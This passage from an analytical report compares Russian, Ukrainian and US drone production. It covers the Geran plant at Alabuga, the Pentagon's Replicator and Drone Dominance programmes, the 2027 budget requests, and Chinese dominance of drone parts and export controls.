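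Russian sources give similar growth rates. AiF (2026), a Moscow newspaper, reports the defence ministry's claim that it more than doubled drone deliveries to the troops in the first half of 2026. The state statistics, which combine drones with aircraft, implied doubling times of 11 to 16 months. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, Kyiv the threat and Moscow its success, so both sides' figures could be too high. The growth rate is still more credible than the absolute numbers, because both sides report it separately, while the absolute numbers come from only one side.

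Russia may also be behind its plan. In June Syrskyi said that Ukraine had 1.5 times as many FPV drones as Russia (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine Now Has 1.5-to-1 Advantage Over Russia in FPV Drones*). If that ratio applies to production and Ukraine makes 8 to 9 million this year, Russia will make only 5.3 to 6 million. But the ratio could equally describe drones in use at the front. RBC-Ukraine's *Up to 9 million drones* reports the EU defence commissioner's statement that Russia could use 7 to 9 million drones in 2026. He may well have been relying on the same Ukrainian intelligence, so his estimate adds little evidence.

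### Geran drones and the Alabuga plant

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone. Russia makes it in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, using blueprints, software and manufacturing knowledge from Iran. The plant finished its first big contract, for 6,000 drones, a year early. Grey Dynamics puts the plant's output at over 5,500 a month, a rate that would fill the same contract in about five weeks. The cost of each drone fell from $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025.

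Many of the workers were young and inexperienced. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Alabuga had recruited about 200 women aged 18 to 22, most of them from African countries, to assemble drones alongside Russian vocational students as young as 16. Some of the women said that recruiters had promised them a work-study programme in fields such as catering. Russia avoided much of the engineering by starting from a drone that Iran had already developed, and a state with a finished design can evidently staff an assembly line without many skilled workers.

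Launches are a firmer guide to Russian production than plans, since Russia can't launch drones it doesn't have. Just Security reports that Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. Ukrainian estimates of Russia's plans vary much more widely. In January 2026, Syrskyi put the planned output at 1,000 drones a day (Lytvyn, 2026). He presumably meant long-range drones, because the FPV plan alone comes to 20,000 a day. Ukrainian military intelligence gave a much lower number in May, reported in Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*.

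| What the figure describes | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drones launched in 2025 | more than 54,000 | 150 |
| Alabuga's output | over 5,500 a month | 180 |
| Planned output of all long-range drones, 2026 | 110,000 | 300 |
| Strike drones within that plan | about 60,000 | 165 |
| Possible rate by early 2027 | | 500 |
| Syrskyi's figure for Russia's plans, January 2026 | | 1,000 |

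Strike drones make up only a little over half of the 2026 plan, so the total can rise quickly without a similar rise in drones that carry a serious warhead. In October, Ukrainian intelligence put the year's order at more than 100,000 drones (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*), which is consistent with the May figure.

Russia is also moving to jet-powered models, which are harder to intercept. *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russia went from its first experiments to 3,000 a month in about two and a half years. Willow Run, a new factory making an aircraft that was already in production, took about three years to reach full volume. A few weeks later, the same outlet's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* put jet drone production at 2,000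 a month. Errors of a third or more are evidently normal in these estimates. The stockpiled drones are older propeller-driven models, so even launch counts miss some of what Russia makes.

Reports on Ukraine's own long-range drones mix launches with production. Zelensky said in August that Ukraine was averaging 300 drones a day "for long-range strikes against Russia" and wanted 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) describes the 300 as daily production, but also cites an analyst who counted an average of 237 launches a day in the spring.

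A count of all drones doesn't show how much less the small ones cost. One Geran costs as much as about 200 FPV drones at Ukrainian prices. If Russia pays similar prices, its 60,000 planned strike drones would cost about $4.2 billion and its 7.3 million FPV drones about $2.6 billion. The strike drones would make up less than 1% of the total number but more than 60% of the cost. The count doesn't show range either, so a country could double it by making more cheap quadcopters and still be unable to hit anything 50 kilometres away. Russia has set aside $12 billion for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents that Zelensky says Ukraine obtained (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

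### How many of these drones are autonomous

Neither government publishes how many of its drones have terminal guidance, and there seems to be no reliable outside count. A Geran can fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot, but the standard model flies to fixed coordinates, so a person has already chosen the target. Kryzhanivska reports that the latest jet-powered Geran-4 has an additional autonomous navigation system. This should help it stay on course when Ukraine jams its satellite signals. The V2U appears to have a different ability, finding a target for itself, but nobody has published a credible figure for how many Russia makes.

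One supplier's deliveries give a minimum for the share of FPV drones with AI guidance. Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, up from earlier shipments in the thousands. Even if all of the kits arrived on time and were fitted to drones made that year, they would have equipped less than 1% of Ukraine's 2025 output. The true share was higher, because Ukrainian firms also sell guidance modules. The newsletter Trench Art describes such guidance as widespread from 2025, but that could mean that most units have some drones with it, even if the great majority of drones do not have it.

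Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying FPV drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target through a thin trailing optical fibre. In late 2025 these were 30 to 50% of the FPV drones in some Russian units and about 15% of Ukraine's, according to Euromaidan Press. A commander who can get enough of them has less reason to wait for better software, so jamming does not necessarily create demand for autonomous weapons.

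Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, are still rare. Grey Dynamics counts roughly 100 test operations in Ukraine, each with 3 to 25 drones, and a person may still have chosen the targets. Together, these operations used at most about 2,500 drones, roughly the number of FPV drones Ukraine now makes in three hours.

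## What US drone programmes promised and delivered, 2023 to 2026

The United States has set two public targets since 2023 for buying drones in bulk, and it has fallen behind on both. The Pentagon promised that Replicator would field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it fielded hundreds. The Drone Dominance Program was due to receive 30,000 small attack drons from its first round by July 2026, and had received 13,440 by late August. Each programme had only about $1 billion to spend over two years, so neither was a full crash programme. Their results are better evidence of how fast the Pentagon can start buying an unfamiliar weapon than of how many drones American factories could make.

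### Replicator's missed deadline

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator in August 2023 with a final deadline of August 2025. She wanted "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough for a commander to risk losing (Greenwalt, *DOD's Replicator Program*, 2023). The Pentagon kept most of the details secret, but *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Air Force Times, January 2025) gives the planned total as 2,500 to 3,000 systems. More than half would be Switchblade 600 loitering munitions, which are one-way attack drones that can stay in the air until they have a target.

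Officials also chose the Altius-600, two small surveillance drones (the Ghost-X and the C-100), and reportedly an underwater vehicle and a drone that catches other drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Even complete success would not have given the United States thousands of weapons that choose their own targets, because some of the systems were unarmed and an operator has to approve each Altius strike.

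T.S. Allen directed the first phase of Replicator until a couple of months before the deadline. At an August 2025 event, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left and had put "thousands more on contract". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that other current and former officials gave the same rough number. If "hundreds" means 300 to 900, Replicator had delivered between a tenth and a little over a third of the planned total. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an exact count, and some members of Congress said they had struggled to get information about the programme.

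The Wall Street Journal gave the best account of what went wrong, which Responsible Statecraft reports in *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. It found that some systems were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when officials selected them. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to produce in the numbers needed. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct a large attack by drones from different companies.

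Delivering every drone on time would not have solved that last problem, because a commander with 1,000 drones from six makers can't use them together if each type needs its own controls. The Pentagon didn't pick the seven companies to work on the software until November 2024, 15 months into a programme that was supposed to last at most 24.

The Switchblade seems to have been a safer choice, since it was already in use in Ukraine. But Aditi Kumar, then second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, recalled at the same event that the manufacturer was still making it "in the single digits". She didn't say whether she meant per week or per month. Either way, more than half of the Pentagon's target depended on a weapon that was hardly being produced. Loidolt's comparison of guided missiles suggests that such low output is a bad starting point for expanding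 production.

The Switchblade also costs well over $100,000, according to Responsible Statecraft, while Ukraine can pay as little as $300 for a drone that does a similar job. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for Replicator over two budget years, or $330,000 to $400,000 for each planned system, although part of the money went to software.

### The defence of Replicator

Kumar replied to the critics that Replicator's leaders had taken some of these risks on purpose. They bought systems nearly ready for mass production but also backed new companies whose products might not be ready within two years, because they wanted more suppliers in the long run. They spent heavily on software because thousands of drones were "not that helpful" to a commander who could not coordinate them.

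Hicks and Sherman, her former speechwriter, argue more broadly in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that Replicator was "never just about buying drones". They write that its purpose was to show the Pentagon how to get a new weapon from prototype to large-scale production, and that it had to do this without the urgency and flexible funding of a war. The first $300 million came from a request to move money out of other programmes.

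Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over his unit. A year later he had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and in exercises they were among his most lethal systems. His staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing. Allen called the change going "from zero to one", but thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

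Still, Hicks chose the number and the deadline herself, and outsiders warned her about both. Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress two months after the launch that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. A count of drones was also an odd measure of success if the real aim was to change how the Pentagon works.

Hicks and Sherman also discuss a programme that did deliver quickly. As defense secretary, Robert Gates got tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, called MRAPs, to American troops. Congressional auditors attributed the programme's success to proven technology, minimal requirements and testing vehicles while factories were already building them. The Marine Corps manager who ran it added that it had an almost unlimited budget and constant support from senior leaders. Hicks and Sherman say that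 the MRAP is a poor model for Replicator because it was a finished product with no emerging technology in it. A state planning a crash programme can use money and priority to build many copies of a finished drone quickly, but they help much less when the drone's software doesn't work yet.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group belonged to Special Operations Command and had less than two years to deliver, according to a summary of the Journal's investigation by WJBC, an Illinois radio station. That would put its deadline around the autumn of 2027. Replicator's second phase, which bought defences against small drones, went to a separate task force.

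Since then it has become even harder to tell how much is arriving. Major General Steven Marks, the group's director, told senators that it had "accelerated development timelines" by having operators and engineers work side by side, but he gave no number of weapons (Marks, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described the group as a "pathfinder" (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). It tests drones and control software with the companies that make them, and the armed services then run many of the programmes, so the group's own output may never have been the right thing to count.

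### The plan for Drone Dominance

Drone Dominance is much easier to track because it buys FPV drones, a simple product that already exists, and publishes its orders and deliveries online. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the effort in July 2025 and wanted every squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026.

The programme has four rounds, called Gauntlets. Companies bring their drones to a military base, where service members fly them through a set of missions and score them. The highest-scoring companies get orders. With each round, the military is supposed to buy more drones from fewer companies at a lower price, so that companies have a reason to invest in larger factories.

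*War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) described the first plan. In February 2026, two of the programme's leaders presented a smaller plan to the Senate in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026). In June, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (War Department, 2026) added a new price target.

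| | December 2025 | February to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total drones | about 340,000 | more than 200,000 |
| Budget | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| First round | 30,000 at $5,000 each | 30,000 at $5,000 each |
| Last round | 150,000 at $2,300 each | 150,000 at about $3,000 each |
| Companies in the last round | 5 | 3 to 5 |

The December figures were at least consistent with each other. The first and last rounds would together cost $495 million, leaving $505 million for 160,000 drones in the two middle rounds, or about $3,200 each. Under the newer plan, the budget is 10% larger and the minimum number of drones is about 40% lower, so the budget per drone has risen from about $2,900 to as much as $5,500. A higher price target in the last round explains some of the increase, but West and Metz gave no reason for the lower number of drones.

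The cut could be smaller than it looks, because "more than 200,000" is a minimum. If the last round still orders 150,000 drones and the second orders 60,000, the total will pass 230,000 even without the third round. In October, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) still used the old figure of 340,000 to describe the programme's ambition.

### Round one: orders, deliveries and inspections

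The Pentagon invited 25 companies to Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026 and announced the top 11 in March. Each of the 11 won a contract for 1,500 to 3,000 drones, depending on its rank. They had to deliver half within 2.5 months and the rest within 4.5, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Counting from early March, half were due by late May and all by late July.

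The programme's website gives figures on the programme's progress for June and August. The June figures come from Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*, and the August figures come from Inside Unmanned Systems.

| Stage | June 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Ordered | 20,000 | 22,320 |
| Shipped or delivered | 2,960 | 13,440 |
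| Accepted after inspection | 1,040 | fewer than 11,440 |

In June, when half of the drones were already due, the companies had shipped 15% of them. By 25 August, about a month after the final deadline, they had delivered 60% of the drones ordered and 45% of those originally planned.

Officials' statements have been less careful than the figures on the programme's website. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, said in June that "we have ordered 30,000", when the website showed 20,000. The third-placed company did not yet have a contract, but that explains less than a third of the difference, because no company's order was larger than 3,000.

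Only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering by 25 August: Neros (2,400 drones), Ukrainian Defense Drones (2,000) and Griffon Aerospace (1,920). The other eight had delivered 7,120 of their 16,000 drones, or about 45%. All three finishers had some existing production. Neros already specialised in making FPV drones in quantity and had been the first to complete an earlier Army order, Griffon was an established maker of target drones, and Ukrainian Defense Drones is the American arm of a Ukrainian mass producer. This fits Loidolt's explanation, but three companies are a small sample, and Skycutter, which also has a Ukrainian partner, had not finished.

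In late August, every drone delivered by Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI was still marked as awaiting inspection. One of these companies was among the three that had "finished", but the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any of its drones. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that inspectors may have found faults or that the paperwork may have been slow.

Deliveries sped up over the summer, to roughly 1,000 drones a week. At that pace, the last of the 22,320 would have arrived in late October, about seven and a half months after the results. No newer count seems to have come out by early December, so the August figures remain the best available. Inside Unmanned Systems attributes most of the delay to a shortage of NDAA-compliant parts.

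A three-month delay is short by Pentagon standards. The Army's shell plant in Mesquite had produced nothing usable after 40 months, while these companies, many of them new to defence work, delivered more than 13,000 drones in under six. But the round is weak evidence about industrial limits because the Pentagon bought so little. At $5,000 each, 22,320 drones cost about $112 million. Firsov's estimate implies that Ukraine makes that many FPV drones in about a day, and Ukraine's purchasing agency placed drone orders worth about 66 times the Pentagon's in the first half of 2026. American companies have never had an order of that size, so nobody knows how they would respond to one.

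### Round two: longer flights and bigger orders

For the second round of the Drone Dominance Program, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event in Michigan in June. The finalists went to Fort Carson, Colorado, in August, where service members flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). All 11 designs in the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in round one had reached 10 km.

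That is a big improvement in about six months, but the two figures measure different things. The round-one figure is a share of drones, while the round-two figure is a count of designs, and a design could reach 15 km once and fail on its next flight. The weaker designs had also dropped out in Michigan, and fewer than half of the finalists took the long-distance test. A drone that flies 15 km can still miss its target.

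The programme has not tested whether drones can choose their own targets, as far as its published results show. West and Metz expected later rounds to include more jamming, and companies to respond by making the drones easier to operate. The War Department wants "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones, but that could mean only terminal guidance. A person flies these drones and finds the target, so the orders do not belong in a count of autonomous weapons.

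The second round had ten winning places, five for long-range strikes and five for close-quarters fighting. Nine companies filled them, because Neros won a place in each category. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them, or roughly 6,700 per company, compared with 2,000 in round one. Some of the winners had not yet shown that they could handle the smaller round-one orders. Skycutter and ModalAI still had unfinished orders and uninspected drones in late August. Perennial Autonomy, which came first for long-range strikes, had no recorded deliveries from round one, though it took over that order late and had supplied many other drones directly to military units.

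Metz had said the Pentagon would place the orders in September. By early December there seems to have been no public confirmation that it had done so, and no count of round-two deliveries.

This makes Hegseth's latest forecast hard to believe. On 14 October he told an Army conference that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years, Oliverio reports. The first two rounds together come to about 82,000 drones even if companies deliver every one. He may have meant the budget year that runs to September 2027, but meeting the forecast would still require large deliveries from round three, which Harper reports should begin about six months after round two.

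The last round is due in the autumn of 2027, about six months after the third ends. The programme's target is to have all of its drones by January 2028. If the companies in the last round also get 4.5 months to deliver, the biggest of the four orders will finish arriving around then or slightly later. A delay like the one in round one would push the final deliveries into the spring.

### The 25,000 systems sent to Central Command

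In early November the Pentagon announced a much larger number, saying it had delivered more than 25,000 systems in 2026 to US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, for about $782 million. The headline of Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) could easily give the impression that all of them were autonomous weapons.

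Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of the systems delivered, about 94%, were for defence against drones. The announcement did not identify them, and the category can include anything from jammers to interceptor drones. A little over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and more than 100 were boats or underwater vehicles. Some of the boats may be armed, since the Pentagon mentioned both reconnaissance and strikes.

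The roughly 1,300 attack drones make up about 5% of the total. They are probably larger than the FPV drones in the Gauntlets, because the Pentagon described them as weapons for deep strikes. Seapower illustrates the announcement with a LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that flew from a Navy ship. It belongs to a squadron that Central Command announced in December 2025. Russia launched about 1,300 Shahed-type drones every nine days in 2025. The Pentagon did not say whether its attack drones can find targets or only fly to coordinates, so even they might not be autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

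The total is very weak evidence of how quickly the United States can field autonomous weapons, but the deliveries still matter. Troops under drone attack may well need 24,000 defensive systems more than another 24,000 attack drones, and a year is fast for the Pentagon.

### A new command by October 2027

Responsibility for drones has moved between offices several times since Replicator began. In response, Hegseth announced a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of an armed service, so that the people who use the drones also have a say in buying them. The target date is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

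Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt is supposed to test the new way of buying. Its leaders are Owen West, who also runs the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Meanwhile, the services are to introduce new military job categories for autonomy.

The command needs legislation. Senators had proposed a similar command months before Hegseth's speech, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Their version would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command with special powers over testing but only "limited acquisition authorities", DefenseScoop reports. That may be less authority than Hegseth wants. As of 3 September, Congress had not passed the defence policy act that would contain the measure, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

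A headquarters could fix some of what went wrong with Replicator, especially that nobody had the authority to make drones from different companies work together. It would do less for Drone Dominance, whose first-round companies had orders but mostly lacked parts. Reorganising also takes time, and the command's target date is only about three months before Drone Dominance is supposed to have bought its last drone.

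### The money requested and the money approved

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them in the 2027 budget year, which began in October. That was more than four times its request the year before, when it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons.

Much of the proposed increase in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget comes from listing other organisations' programmes under its name. On paper, the budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of over 24,000%. A Pentagon official, who put the total at $53.6 billion, told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" unmanned efforts across the department.

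Drones are also only part of the $53.6 billion. Oliverio gives the breakdown:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against them
- $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack
- $4.5 billion for software and other work that lets machines operate together
- $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel.

Less than a third of the money, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems, which can include boats and surveillance aircraft as well as weapons. That is still about 15 times the whole budget of Drone Dominance. If Congress approved it, lack of money would no longer be a good explanation for small orders.

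Congress has not approved the request. Most of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April. In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, though Oliverio notes that this may not be the same money. In late November Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" to use the procedure (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Congress had not settled the ordinary spending bill for 2027 either.

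The ordinary bills would give the new group much less. *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026) reported in June that the House version would give the group $1 billion and the counter-drone task force $1.4 billion. The group would get less than 2% of what the Pentagon requested under its name. The armed services also buy drones from their own budgets, so total spending would be higher, but still far below the April request.

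The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to the use of one-time money as well as to the amount. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders every year, and that one-time money doesn't give them that assurance. The committee's bill would add nearly $92 billion to the Pentagon's ordinary request, some of it for drones and counter-drone technology.

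The committee also found that the Pentagon had been slow to use the one-time money it already had. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, which funds Drone Dominance, the department had committed only half of the law's defence funds to contracts or other obligations.

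## Parts, materials and China's manufacturing position

The American companies in Drone Dominance delivered late despite having firm orders, most likely because they could not get enough parts that US law allows. China is the cheapest source of almost everything in a small drone. According to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the London think tank RUSI, China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their components. Autonomous weapons need the same motors, batteries and airframes as piloted drones, so a shortage of these parts would slow the production of both.

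### A small attack drone, part by part

An FPV drone usually has four electric motors. A flight controller receives the pilot's commands by radio and signals a speed controller, which feeds the motors current from the battery. A camera and a video transmitter send live video to the pilot. An autonomous drone also needs a small computer, connected between the camera and the flight controller, to recognise targets.

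The table below sets China's position beside two measures of other suppliers. War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) counts the American companies that meet US rules on Chinese parts, or claim to, but doesn't measure how much they can make. The Ukrainian shares are based on manufacturers' own estimates, from interviews that Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues conducted in late 2025 for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. The last column gives what could be possible within a year.

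| Part | China's position | US firms | Made in Ukraine | Possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | main source of Ukraine's carbon fibre | 36 | 85% | 100% |
| Motors | about 90% of the magnets | 16 | 12% | 50% |
| Batteries | two-thirds of lithium refining | about 10 | packs, but no cells | no estimate |
| Flight and speed controllers | only maker of one standard chip | 17 | 25% | 75% |
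| Thermal cameras | over 80% of germanium | 16 (all cameras) | 14% | 90% |
| Radio control link | cheapest source of chips and boards | 17 | 70% | 100% |
| Navigation | one of several sources | 6 | modules, but no chips | no estimate |
| Explosive charge and fuze | no estimate | 16 (all payloads) | no estimate | no estimate |

**Motors** are simple enough for hobbyists to build by hand, but making thousands of identical ones cheaply is much harder. The head of one American drone company told Tollast that China had spent 30 years getting better at it. The Ukrainian start-up Motor-G spent a year and a half developing its motors before starting mass production in December 2024. According to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, it was making almost 100,000 a month by autumn 2025, enough for about 25,000 drones. In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) think the United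 States could set up an entirely domestic motor line in 12 months and make motors for about $30 each.

Of a drone's parts, experts worry most about the **magnets** inside the motors. The magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and weaker ones would make the motors too heavy. Each small motor needs 5 to 15 grams of magnet, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, so a million four-motor drones need 20 to 60 tonnes. China made about 300,000 tonnes in 2024. Tollast expected Europe to make only 2,000 tonnes in 2025, but even that could in principle supply more than 30 million FPV drones a year if governments put drones ahead of cars. One large wind turbine can contain enough magnet for at least 5,000 drones.

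The quantity is therefore small enough for a crash programme to obtain. But China also does 98% of the world's rare-earth refining, so a magnet factory elsewhere may still depend on Chinese metal. Non-Chinese magnets can cost ten times as much, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

**Batteries** are already available from outside China. Chinese firms dominate the small, high-discharge type that quadcopters use, but Ukrainian companies also assemble packs from Korean and Taiwanese cells for $90 to $130 each, about the same price as foreign packs. Feldmann and Keselman's figures imply about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per drone. Ten million drones would need 0.3% of the battery manufacturing capacity they expected the United States to have in 2026, though much of that capacity is for cars, and a factory would have to switch to a different kind of cell to supply drones. China would still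 dominate lithium and graphite processing.

**Speed controllers and flight controllers** contain many components that few Western firms make at Chinese prices. A Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents, while an American or German one costs $1 to $1.50. The AT7456E chip, which overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, comes only from China, but a drone with no pilot could do without it. Companies can assemble the boards within months, but making the chips requires semiconductor plants that Ukraine does not have and that take years to build.

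Ordinary **cameras** are less of a problem. Sony makes the sensors for some approved drones, and Feldmann and Keselman suggest diverting production from American factories that make car cameras. Thermal cameras are harder to replace because their lenses use germanium.

**Navigation and computing chips** depend least on China. Swiss, German, Japanese and American firms make satellite receivers and motion sensors. The American companies Nvidia and Qualcomm design the chips in most onboard computers, and Auterion builds its AI-capable flight controllers in Texas and Kyiv. The chips that make a drone autonomous are so among the easier parts to buy outside China, as long as Taiwan's chip factories keep working. Tollast reports that only a small percentage of tactical drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target on their own, and attributes this to the difficulty of training the software.

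Ukraine makes most of its own radio control links, but up to half of the components in its communications equipment are still Chinese. Replacing the most specialised filters and amplifiers would take several years. Fibre-optic drones are controlled through a cable instead of by radio, but Ukrainian buyers say Russians have outbid them for Chinese fibre after a seller had accepted their offer.

These studies cover the **explosive charge and fuze** in much less detail, and there seems to be no good estimate of China's share. Crews in Ukraine have often used warheads from existing anti-tank weapons, which works until the stocks run out. Making millions of new charges would take explosives that a country's shell factories also need, and the US Army already has trouble supplying its shell factories.

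### What US law bans, and what the bans cost

Section 848 of the 2020 defence policy act bars the US military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data links, cameras, camera mounts or operating software. The list does not include motors, batteries or magnets. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's approval system had a "loophole" for motors until shortly before June 2026.

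Checks vary in strictness. The government has verified the supply chains of 67 complete drones on its "Blue List", and it separately approves parts from 135 companies. Other companies can simply declare that they comply. Even approved drones contain Chinese sensors, motors and circuit boards, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Tollast cites a 2024 survey of 200 companies that make circuit boards in the United States, 44% of which could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

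The rules raise prices. In 2025 a compliant flight controller and speed controller cost about $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70 in Ukraine. Three of Tollast's interviewees said that some components cost up to ten times as much without China. Extra costs like these could easily double the price of a drone that Ukraine buys for $300 to $400, but they account for only a small part of the $5,000 per drone that the Pentagon agreed to pay in the first round of Drone Dominance.

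Their effect on speed is less certain. The first round ran about three months late. Inside Unmanned Systems calls an almost industry-wide shortage of compliant sensors, motors, batteries, computer chips, speed controllers and navigation systems the "likely culprit", but doesn't show which part delayed which company. Three companies finished under the same rules, so at least some firms could get everything they needed. Neros also won a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

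Programme officials intended the orders to create a shortage, which would give parts makers a reason to expand. That may be sensible industrial policy, but the first round therefore shows how the industry performs before its suppliers have had time to respond. A three-year crash programme would give them that time.

### How far Ukraine has replaced Chinese parts

DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that F-Drones, the Ukrainian company behind one of the three finishers, began in 2023 with only Chinese parts. Within a year it had local frames and antennas, and by 2025 it was making its own flight controllers, speed controllers, radio modems and video links. Its cameras come from another Ukrainian company, which buys components in Europe.

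Most of the industry has moved more slowly. Of 30 manufacturers the Snake Island Institute surveyed in 2025, 29 still imported parts from China, although 23 planned to stop. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) found in June that Chinese parts could still make up 40% of the parts used at some companies.

A similar figure, 38%, is often cited and easy to misread. Defence24 gives it as the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones in 2025. The Snake Island Institute uses customs records to give it as China's share of the value of *imported* components in the first half of 2025, down from nearly 90% at the start of 2024. A Chinese magnet inside a motor from another country would not count as Chinese, and some Chinese goods reach Ukraine through intermediaries in countries such as Poland.

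The customs records also seem to miss many imported components. They show $135 million of drone components entering Ukraine in 2024, when the country made 2.2 million drones. That is about $62 per drone, implausibly little for an industry that imported most of its parts. Many batteries and chips probably entered under other headings. The 38% figure is therefore a poor measure of the shift away from China, though the shift is real.

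Ukraine still imports its magnets, battery cells and navigation chips, along with nearly all daylight cameras and most of the complex circuit boards. Component makers told Savchii and colleagues that they could expand if drone companies ordered more. The drone companies replied that Chinese parts were cheaper and available immediately.

Ukraine's own policies made this worse. Finished components entered the country tax-free, but companies that imported magnets to make motors had to pay tax on them. Parts makers without state contracts also struggled to obtain the official status that helps firms protect their workers from the draft, so a motor maker could lose its engineers while the drone assembler it supplied kept its own.

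### China's export controls and their effects

China has tightened its rules in steps, most of which the Snake Island Institute lists:

- June 2023: a ban on exporting long-range drones heavier than 7 kg to Russia or Ukraine.
- September 2023: licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment.
- September 2024: restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
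- April 2025: licences for several rare earths and some neodymium magnets.

As a result, foreign makers faced higher prices and delays. Ukrainian companies said in early 2024 that some components had tripled in price, and 12 of the 30 in the 2025 survey reported delays from China. The price American buyers paid for a good infrared module rose from $400–500 to over $1,500. After the magnet rules took effect, car makers slowed production, and some defence contractors were offered samarium, another metal used in magnets, at 60 times its normal price.

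In 2024 China also stopped battery exports to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, because of the company's dealings with Taiwan, according to CEPA. Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military.

Russia has had easier access to Chinese parts. Chinese firms reportedly sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. The founder of TAF Drones was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese motor factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory.

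Ukraine's drone output still rose by a factor of about 1.8 in 2025, the first full year after the September 2024 restrictions. One manufacturer estimated that buying through third countries added only 1 to 2% to the price, and that delays did more harm than the higher price.

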